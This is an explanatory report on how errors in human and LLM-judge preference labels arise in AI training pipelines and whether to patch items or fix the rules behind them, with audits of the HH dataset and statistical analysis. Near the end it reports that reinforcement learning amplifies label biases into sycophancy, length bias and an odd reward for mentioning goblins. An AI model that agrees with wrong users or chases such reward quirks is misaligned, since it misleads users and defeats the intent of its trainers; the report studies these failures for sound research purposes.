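# Root-cause analysis and item-level patching in AI safety feedback pipelines

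## How human feedback is collected and two ways to correct a bad label

Developers of AI language models train and test them on judgements of their responses. A person or another language model decides whether a response is acceptable, or which of two responses is better, and the developer turns many thousands of these decisions into a training signal. Some of the decisions are wrong. A team that finds a wrong one can apply an item-level patch, which means relabelling, deleting or replacing the flawed items, or adding a counterexample, without changing what caused the error. Alternatively, it can carry out a root-cause analysis, which means tracing the error to the conditions that produced it so that the team can change them.

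Which correction is worth the effort depends on the kind of error. A random error is a wrong judgement unrelated to the content of the responses, such as a misplaced click. A systematic error is a wrong judgement that goes in the same direction whenever some feature is present, as when graders keep picking the longer answer whatever it contains. A model trained on such judgements can learn the same bias. The remaining questions are what development teams do when they find bad labels and which correction better prevents systematic errors in the training signal.

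### From written policy to judgement

The feedback pipeline runs from a written policy through instructions, sampled responses, judgements and a reward signal to a trained model. The policy describes how the model should behave. One example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. RTInsights reported in *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* that OpenAI meant the Spec to guide the researchers and data labelers who produce its training data.

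Labelers also need instructions for each task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes excerpts from the instructions used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. Labelers had to check whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these criteria conflicted, they had to rank the more truthful and harmless output higher in most cases. A much more helpful output could rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. The team amended the instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent.

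A rubric is a set of written criteria that a person or a model uses to grade a response, and some teams now write one for every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts. Some of its ten criteria are tagged "hard rule" (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and others "principle" (clear, well organised).

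Next the team samples prompts and responses. For InstructGPT, the reward-model training set had about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each. Every ranking is split into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen response is often only the better of those available. The label can be correct even when both responses are wrong.

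For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports. They had to pick one report from each pair and give their main reason in one to three sentences, which the researchers kept for auditing and did not train on. Annotators could mark their confidence, and low-confidence pairs were reviewed again. Even careful annotators disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a label that a reviewer disputes is not necessarily wrong.

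Many teams replace or supplement people with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two responses according to a principle from a written list. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that people make more random errors and LLM judges make more systematic ones. Consistent with this view of AI feedback, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that LLM judges' preference patterns differed substantially from people's, and that the judges sometimes relied on surface features such as the length of a response or the year of a citation.

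### From judgements to a trained model

Most developers do not train the main model on the labels directly. They first train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a judge prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two.

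Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss is about 0.13 and the pair has little further effect. If the labeler chose B by mistake, the loss is about 2.13, and the pair pulls the scores together roughly seven times as hard as the correct label would push them apart. Many correct labels counteract a single mistake like this, but a group of wrong labels that share a feature can teach the reward model to score that feature highly.

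*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used the formula to learn from people's choices between short video clips, and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This assumption accounts for misplaced clicks but not for errors that people all make in the same direction.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses it to train the main model by reinforcement learning. The main model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep responses within the range where the scores are accurate.

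*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. The method divides the probability that the model in training gives to a response by the probability that the starting model gives to it, and uses the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant β, as the response's reward. With this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss depends only on the language model. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to their labels. A mislabelled pair therefore affects the language model directly, and the team has no separate reward model to inspect for a pattern.

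Preference training is now one of several stages in the recipes Lambert describes, which also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforcement learning with rubric scores as the reward. A faulty answer key or rubric can produce wrong rewards in those stages, even though no human label is involved.

### Red-team transcripts and evaluation items

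A red-team transcript records a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. It enters the pipeline at the stage where the team samples prompts and responses. If the model gave dangerous instructions, the transcript supplies a prompt and a bad response, and the team can add a better response to the same prompt to make a preference pair. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists adversarial examples among the ways to improve feedback data. The team can also keep the transcript out of training and use it as a test.

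Evaluation items, each a test question or task with its reference answer or grader, enter at the end of the pipeline. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to test its models against the Model Spec, each with a short rubric. In one, the developer instructs the model to always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, any response other than one haiku fails. A grader model scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

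Guo and Wolfe also checked the rubrics. For each prompt they wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them compliant or not, and compared the labels with the rubric's verdicts. Where the two differed, a reviewer had to do a small-scale root-cause analysis, deciding whether the fault lay in the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, also compared human and automatic judgments. Legal annotators wrote rubrics. Rules or a model then scored the responses, and people checked the resulting pairs. The researchers kept only the pairs where the human check agreed with the automatic preference. Deleting the disputed pairs cleans the test set but does not repair a bad rubric.

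### Where an error can start

A wrong training signal can arise at six levels: the individual judgement, the annotator, the instruction, the data source, the weighting of reward signals and the code. Each level has its own corrections.

Casper and colleagues attribute mistakes in single judgements to limited time, attention and care, and add that paying evaluators per example gives them an incentive to cut corners. An item-level patch suits these mistakes. Teams can also collect several labels for each pair and use the majority label.

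When one annotator is the problem, the errors recur across that person's labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mixing "gold-standard" examples with known answers into the queue and flagging annotators who miss too many. The team can then retrain or replace those annotators and redo their labels. It can also combine votes with a method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly. These tools work less well when annotators make the same mistake, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across annotators.

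When labelers make the same mistake, the cause is often the instruction. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarise text and found that they had mostly learned to copy. With 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. One explanation is that the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The researchers also suggested that, because copying is easy to check, labelers could work fast by looking mainly for it, and quality control missed this. The bad labels look the same in both cases, but the first explanation calls for a new instruction and the second for closer supervision of labelers.

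The correction at this level is a rule-level fix, which means changing the instruction, rubric, prompt or policy that generates judgements and then redoing the affected judgements. Sometimes the whole task needs a new design. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would resolve the difficulties of an ambiguous task, and suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. The policy itself may also be at fault. When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

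A data source may be a vendor's workforce, an LLM judge or the thumbs-up button in a product. If the source itself is biased, the team can make a source-level fix by removing or repairing the whole source or reward signal. Lambert reports that buyers of human preference data expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* proposes repairing LLM judges by letting them open the documents that a response cites.

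Labels can also be sound when the criteria are weighted wrongly. The InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these were what the team really cared about. The same label could therefore be right under the training priorities but wrong under those used for evaluation. A team that combines several reward signals, or several criteria in one rubric, can change their weights and train again without changing the underlying judgements.

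The fault can also lie in the code. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers had followed their instruction to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only such text, even from innocent prompts. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The labels were all correct, so relabelling would not have helped. The researchers suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler stop the training run.

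### A running example

In an invented example, a team that builds a general-purpose assistant audits 200 preference pairs from its training set and finds 12 wrong labels. Nine of them fall under one rubric clause, "prefer the answer that settles the question", which governs 40 of the 200 pairs. The other three have nothing obvious in common.

In one of the nine, a user describes a mole and asks whether it is cancerous. Response A is an unqualified "no". Response B explains that a description is not enough to tell, lists the warning signs and recommends seeing a doctor. The labeler chose A, as the clause required.

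The team could relabel the 12 pairs and retrain. This is quick, and the mole pair would then favour the right answer. But the clause would still be in the rubric, so labelers, or an LLM judge working from the same rubric, would apply it to the next batch. Pairs outside the audit would also keep the labels the clause produced.

Or the team could ask why nine errors involve the same clause. Suppose it finds that the clause's writer wanted to discourage evasive answers and did not think of questions that the available facts cannot settle. The team rewrites the clause to tell labelers to prefer the answer that settles the question if the facts allow, and otherwise to prefer the one that explains what is missing. Labelers then relabel all 40 pairs, including the 31 that the audit had passed, and every other pair in the training set that the clause governs. The three unrelated errors still need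 item-level patches.

The rewrite costs more, at a dollar or more for each human judgement. It could also lead labelers to prefer cautious answers even when a question has a clear answer. Redoing the 40 pairs may not reveal this, since the team wrote the new clause with those pairs in view. The team would need a held-out test on situations unlike those used to make the correction, including both questions that the facts settle and questions that they don't.

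## Where label errors come from and what annotation teams do about them

Most published audits of preference data examine HH (short for "helpful and harmless"), a collection of about 160,000 preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. In the helpful part, people picked the more helpful of two responses from a language model. In the harmless part, they picked the more harmful one, and the dataset records the other as preferred. HH is old, but it is public and widely used, while the data behind current commercial models is mostly private.

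### An audit of causes

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, first compared the HH labels with the scores of eight reward models that had ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each pair, they counted how many models preferred the same response as the human label. The label matched none of the models' preferences for 7.1% of pairs, one to three for another 18.7%, and all eight for 37.1%. In the harmless part of the dataset, it matched three or fewer for 39% of pairs, compared with 21% in the helpful part.

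Reward models are not a neutral standard. These eight had learned from other preference data, and any mistake they share would look like a mistake in HH. So the researchers also drew 40 pairs at random from each of four levels of agreement and had three people judge all 160. As in the original project, these annotators had no strict definition of "better". Unlike the original labelers, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they had to explain their answers. The researchers then read the explanations and sorted the unreliable pairs into six causes, with separate shares for three groups of pairs:

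| Cause | All eight reward models contradicted the label | Annotators called both responses bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
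| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Most of the labels that all eight models contradicted (64%) were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the labeler chose the response that suggested board games again. Item-level patching suits errors like this. But the 64% figure comes from at most 40 pairs, and the group is a small part of HH. Even if 64% of the whole group were mistakes, they would make up about 4.5% of the dataset, far less than the quarter that had little or no support from the reward models.

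When the three annotators disagreed, some preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question, or they saw the same flaw but differed over how much it mattered. Almost none of these disagreements came from carelessness. When annotators called both responses bad, it was usually because both gave harmful advice or both were false or irrelevant. The original labelers had to pick one anyway. Relabelling can't fix such a pair, because the question forces a choice when neither response deserves to win. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding a "both are bad" option, which is a rule-level fix, and suggest that labelers recheck any label that every reward model contradicts.

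They patched the items in HH itself in bulk. They flipped every label that all eight models contradicted, deleted the low-agreement pairs in the harmless part, and kept the pairs where the disagreement seemed to be a matter of taste. They chose the patch for each group based on the diagnosis but, as is usually the case for outside auditors of a finished dataset, could not change how the labels had been collected.

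### Pairs with no clear winner

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied HH using a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that had been trained on HH and three other datasets. The model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of HH pairs, compared with 43% for an earlier version not trained on HH. Training on HH therefore helped overall, although in 8% of pairs it turned a ranking that matched the human label into one that did not.

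To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, neither response came out ahead, and when the researchers read the pairs themselves, they confirmed that the two responses were often hard to tell apart. In the other pairs, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when neither had. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous entries are partly responsible for the mismatch, but they add that the reward model may be too inaccurate to separate similar responses.

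*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes sending only the hardest pairs to human annotators, treats a similar share of HH labels as mistakes. The researchers trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label it contradicted, 25% of those in HH and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries. They treated the flipped labels as correct in their experiments. They inferred from a retraining test that the flips had corrected more labels than they had made wrong.

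That may be right on balance, but if many of these pairs have no clear winner, flipping the label often replaces one arbitrary choice with another. The method also misses systematic errors, because a reward model that has learned a bias from the labels will leave the biased labels unchanged. This is why Yeh and colleagues preferred models trained elsewhere.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

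These audits assume that the labeler had a preference but may have recorded it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used two datasets in which the same person rated identical or similar items: PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is.

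The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it, and another 14 to preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real view that had not yet settled. These shares depend partly on the definitions, because the researchers used an item's content to tell the first two groups apart, so a large swing on a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost automatically.

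PluriHarms compared ratings for seven pairs of closely related prompts. Three pairs were paraphrases, and their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

In PluriHarms, such swings did not cancel out over many annotators, as random ones would tend to. The more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators raised average harm ratings and flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the unfiltered ratings would learn a more permissive standard.

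The filtered verdicts may still be wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and severity may come partly from how the scale works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Their results count against hiring better annotators as a solution. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. It also wasn't limited to a few outliers, since the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. Asking for the label again in these cases would only produce another arbitrary number. The researchers instead recommend changing how the question is asked, or giving less weight to answers on items that nobody has a view about.

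### Error or legitimate disagreement

A team that wants to correct errors has to separate them from differences of opinion. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that makes this distinction based on the reason for a label. A label is an error if the reason is invalid, such as a slip or a misread instruction. If two people label a text differently for valid reasons, because it has two meanings or the judgement depends on values, neither is wrong.

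Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide the causes further, using a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They list five sources of bad or conflicting labels, each with its own remedies:

- **Error:** the annotator did not follow the instructions. The team can retrain, advise or remove that person.
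- **Ambiguity:** the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label. The team should improve the instructions or the set of categories.
- **Impossibility:** the item itself does not contain enough information. The team should process the data again or drop the item.
- **Subjectivity:** the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. Here too the team should revise the instructions or the categories.
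- **Identity:** the wrong kind of annotator produced the label, as when a language model answers a question about human preferences. The team should filter out those annotators.

In this report's terms, ambiguity and subjectivity need a rule-level fix, and identity often needs a source-level one. None of the five fully covers the mole pair from the invented audit. The clause "prefer the answer that settles the question" was clear and the labeler followed it, but the label was still wrong because the clause did not express what the team wanted. Harvey and colleagues treat this kind of error separately, asking whether the instructions capture the concept they are meant to measure.

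The mole pair also shows why agreement between annotators doesn't reliably reveal systematic errors. Ten labelers working from the same clause would probably all choose the unqualified "no", and the team would record perfect agreement. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they share a wrong assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. Low agreement is easier to notice, but teams can misinterpret it. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that annotation managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large groups of annotators without paying them. If the items were ambiguous or impossible to label, a new group of annotators would disagree too.

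Annotation teams have long judged annotators by how often they agree with the majority. *SherLIiC* (2019), a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, excluded crowdworkers who matched the majority answer less than 80% of the time and collected replacement labels. The remaining workers dissented much more often when the majority said that the statement did follow, which the paper attributes to their strictness. Excluding people who often disagree with the majority can therefore remove careful annotators as well as careless ones.

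Several tests can help a team tell the causes apart. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which distinguishes impossible items from ambiguous instructions. They also suggest asking the same person to label an item again later. Someone who gives the same answer both times probably holds a real view, and someone who changes it may be guessing.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a gap in this second test. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass a repeat test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values although they are answering different questions. To discover this, the team has to investigate how annotators understand the instruction, for instance by interviewing them. The written explanations that Yeh and colleagues collected serve a similar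 purpose.

LLM judges raise the same problem. Xu and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. Two people who did not help to write the answer key label a small sample using the model's instructions. The method then attributes part of the model's error rate to the task:

task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

Here m is the model's error rate and h is the human one, calculated separately for near misses and for larger errors on an ordered scale. If the model is wrong on 30% of items and people on 20%, the formula attributes 12 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model. This is a rough guide, because the formula uses only the two rates and ignores whether people and the model go wrong on the same items. If both erred on the same 20% of items, it would be natural to suspect the task or the answer key in nearly all of them, but the formula would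 attribute only half of the errors to the task.

### What teams report doing

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) is the broadest survey of annotation practice. It covers 591 publications, up to November 2022, that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data. These were research datasets of all kinds, so the figures describe the field's habits before preference data became common.

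Researchers in 22% of these projects reported correcting items, 15% reported filtering items out and 13% reported removing annotators. Only 10% reported refining the guidelines or the set of categories, and 8% reported giving annotators feedback. A project could count in more than one of these groups. Many reported no corrective step, but the share is unclear because the paper's text implies 59% and one of its tables gives 45%.

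On these figures, item-level patches were about twice as common as rule-level fixes. The gap nearly disappears among projects that worked in repeated rounds. Of all projects, 12% used the rounds to correct items and 10% used them to refine guidelines after a pilot study. Klie and colleagues recommend revising the guidelines to cover difficult cases rather than filtering those cases out, and note that a revision may mean reviewing or discarding earlier labels. That extra work may be one reason fewer teams revise their guidelines.

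The count has limits. One researcher classified all the publications, they came from leading conferences, and a team that rewrote its guidelines may not have thought it worth mentioning. The paper itself describes its picture of the field as optimistic.

Audits of finished datasets were often small as well. Only 18% of the projects reported an error rate, and the median sample across the error checks was 200 items. The invented team also checked 200 pairs and found 12 errors, a rate of 6%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. A real example is TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Its creators checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later inspected every item and put the figure at 23.9%.

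Interviews help explain why teams choose one correction over another. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed checked quality by reading some of the labels to see whether they looked right, and they did not document or publish these checks. Seven calculated agreement between annotators. Several said that high agreement does not mean the labels are correct, but they still aimed for it because reviewers expect it. Very few had asked annotators to label the same item twice, and one did not know of anyone ever having done so.

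Trying to improve agreement can also lead a team to change a rule for the wrong reason. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The coders could not agree whether an exchange full of interruptions should count as one reference or three, so the team chose a longer unit of text, which it expected to improve agreement. This rule-level fix dealt with the disagreement, but the data no longer recorded how often a stereotype was repeated. The team had wanted to measure repetition, which affects how strongly listeners respond to a stereotype.

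*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of error in labelling camera, radar and laser data for automated driving, based on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. One of the most frequently mentioned was the lack of a feedback loop between the people who find errors and the people who can change the process. A quality expert at an annotation company said that "teams cannot adjust their approach during annotation, and mistakes get repeated".

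Label errors arise partly because several companies share the work. A car maker writes the requirements and suppliers pass them on, but they may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. One interviewee reported that the guidelines did not define which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators decided for themselves. Another said that annotators often did not know what the data was for and thought they could do better if they knew. The annotation company can relabel an item on its own, but it may need the agreement of a client two steps away to fix the requirement.

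However, an expert at the same annotation company said that its staff frequently revise clients' guidelines, some of which run to 140 pages. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier industry interviews less favourably, describing unclear definitions and updates made only in response to problems. It proposes that clients and annotators agree in writing, before work starts, on the purpose of the data, how to treat difficult cases and who owns the guidelines. The two papers share authors, so they are not independent evidence.

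Saeeda and colleagues also showed their list of errors to four practitioners, who said it would help with root-cause analysis. The study did not test whether teams that used the list made fewer errors.

There is much less evidence from inside AI laboratories. OpenAI itself provided the accounts of the InstructGPT team amending its instructions and of the company adjusting its Model Spec, and neither account gives the number of labels that staff redid after a rule changed. A few of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had worked on annotation in industry laboratories, but the study does not report separately on preference data for commercial models. People also tend to describe the process they meant to follow, and they may forget that they quietly relabelled a batch. Dated versions of a laboratory's guidelines, matched to the labels redone after each change, would be much stronger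 evidence of what its teams do, but none of these studies had access to them.

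## What statistics predicts about random and systematic errors

Laboratories publish little about what their corrections achieve, but statistical theory predicts some of the effects. Random errors weaken a training signal, and more data can compensate for them. Systematic errors change what the signal rewards, and more data from the same process only reinforces the error in the reward model. The theory also implies that careless root-cause analysis, in which a team rewrites its rules after every random error, will make the labels worse.

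### Random flips

Suppose that careful judges would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that each label then has the same chance e of flipping. A label can favour A in two ways. Either the judge preferred A and the label did not flip, or the judge preferred B and it did:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 80% and e, the share of labels that flip, is 10%, then 74% of labels favour A. If e is 40%, 56% favour A. A's lead shrinks as e rises, but A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the order reverses. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with noisy preferences, proves that the model that best fits such labels under direct preference optimization (DPO) reproduces this formula.

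More data helps, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) showed in *Provably Robust DPO*. They proved that the trained model's reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows no faster than

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of adjustable parameters. To offset the flips, a team therefore needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels flip, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

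The guarantee applies to a version of DPO with a corrected loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Over many flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel on average, leaving the loss for the true label. The team only needs to know how many labels are wrong, not which ones. However, the proof assumes that the team knows e, that e is the same for every pair whatever the responses contain, and that the model has a simplified mathematical form.

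Random errors can still make a model much worse when the amount of data is fixed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model on 19,852 preference pairs after flipping some of the labels at random. With 10% flipped, the DPO model won 45.9% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped it won 34.5%. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, given the true flip rate, raised these win rates to 49.4% and 40.0%.

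Majority votes also help if the errors are independent. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time.

### Errors that follow a feature

Now suppose that labelers give a bonus b to any response with a confident tone, whether or not the confidence is justified. With c = 1 for a confident response and c = 0 for any other, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

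P(label favours A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b[c(A) − c(B)])

A reward model that can recognise a confident tone fits these labels best by scoring each response as r + bc, so it learns the bonus. Nothing in the labels shows that the bonus is a mistake, because people who really valued confidence would produce the same data.

If two responses are equally good but only one is confident, a half-point bonus for confidence makes that one win 62% of the time. With 100 such pairs, the bonus can be estimated only as between about 0.1 and 0.9, but with 10,000 the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.54. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.5, although the right value is 0. A reward model that learns this bonus will misrank every pair in which the confident response is worse by less than half a point.

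Asking more people doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses annotators whose judgements shift because they work under stress. These shifts average out if they are independent and centred on the right answer, but shifts that persist in one direction remain after averaging, even when the annotators never influence one another. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it isn't evidence that such shifts are common.

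Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a simulation with known true preferences. When 10–40% of labels flipped at random, the preference direction that DPO learned was off by 0.383 radians on average, or about 22 degrees. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error was 0.591 radians, or about 34 degrees. Training on the correct labels left an error of about 9 degrees in both set-ups, so the second task was not much harder in itself. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction brought the fitted scores closer to the true ones overall but did not reduce the error in direction (0.383 and 0.592 radians), because it treats every pair alike.

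Reinforcement learning then makes the bias larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here k is the strength of the optimisation, which increases as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model answers unsettled questions confidently 30% of the time, and the half-point bonus is the only difference in score. The share of confident answers rises to 41% with k = 1, 84% with k = 5, and 98% with k = 10.

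Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's responses, the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(k × score). When optimisation is weak, this means that responses with the behaviour score higher on average than those without it. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. If the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, there is little to amplify. When optimisation is strong, a few responses with very high scores can change whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The proof uses an ideal formula that real training only approximates.

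The best-known example is response length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which a slight preference for longer responses in the data became dramatic after training. The rewarded feature can also be one nobody would think to check. For example, a reward signal at OpenAI favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

A written rule against the bias may not prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma compared responses using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper suggests fixing this at the source by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours and negative weights for desirable ones. This works only for behaviours someone has already named and can measure.

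*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias shifts training pressure to other features that correlate with quality. It cites two methods that weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

### The invented audit at 100,000 pairs

If the invented audit's 12 errors in 200 pairs are typical of a training set of 100,000 pairs, about 6,000 labels are wrong. The clause "prefer the answer that settles the question", which covered nine of the 12 errors, applies to 20,000 pairs and accounts for 4,500 of the wrong labels. The other 1,500 are scattered over the remaining 80,000 pairs.

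| Correction | Judgements needed | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the 12 pairs found | 12 | 12 | 5,988 |
| Relabel everything under the old clause | 100,000 | Up to 1,500 | At least 4,500 |
| Rewrite the clause and redo its pairs | 20,000 | Up to 4,500 | At least 1,500 |
| Rewrite the clause and redo everything | 100,000 | Up to 6,000 | Possibly none |

Relabelling the 12 pairs leaves 99.8% of the errors. Relabelling the pairs the clause applies to can remove three quarters of them, at about 4.4 judgements per error corrected. Finding the scattered errors by checking the other 80,000 pairs would take about 53 judgements per error.

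The scattered errors also matter less. They affect 1.9% of the pairs outside the clause, and if they are random, Chowdhury and colleagues' formula implies that about 8% more data would compensate for them. The error rate under the clause is 22.5%, which is below one half but averages over questions the facts can settle, where the clause works, and questions they can't, where it may produce the wrong label nearly every time. If it does, e is close to 1 for those questions, and the reward model learns the reverse of the right order.

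These totals are rough. Nine errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with about 2,400 to 8,300 in the full set, and the clause's true share of all errors could be between about half and nine tenths. The new clause will also produce errors of its own. If it caused labelers to mislabel 10% of the 15,500 pairs that were labeled correctly before, it would add 1,550 errors and reduce the net gain from 4,500 to 2,950; at 29%, the gain would disappear.

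A team could in principle relabel all 4,500 pairs without changing the clause, but to find them it would need a description of what they have in common, which would be most of the new rule. If the old clause stayed, the next 100,000 pairs would contain another 4,500 errors.

### When to suspect the rule

The team can check whether nine errors out of 12 under one clause might be a coincidence. The clause covers a fifth of the pairs. If errors were spread evenly, each would have a 20% chance of falling under it, and the expected number would be 2.4. The probability of nine or more is

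Σ C(12, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(12−k), for k = 9 to 12, which is about 0.00006

or roughly one in 16,000.

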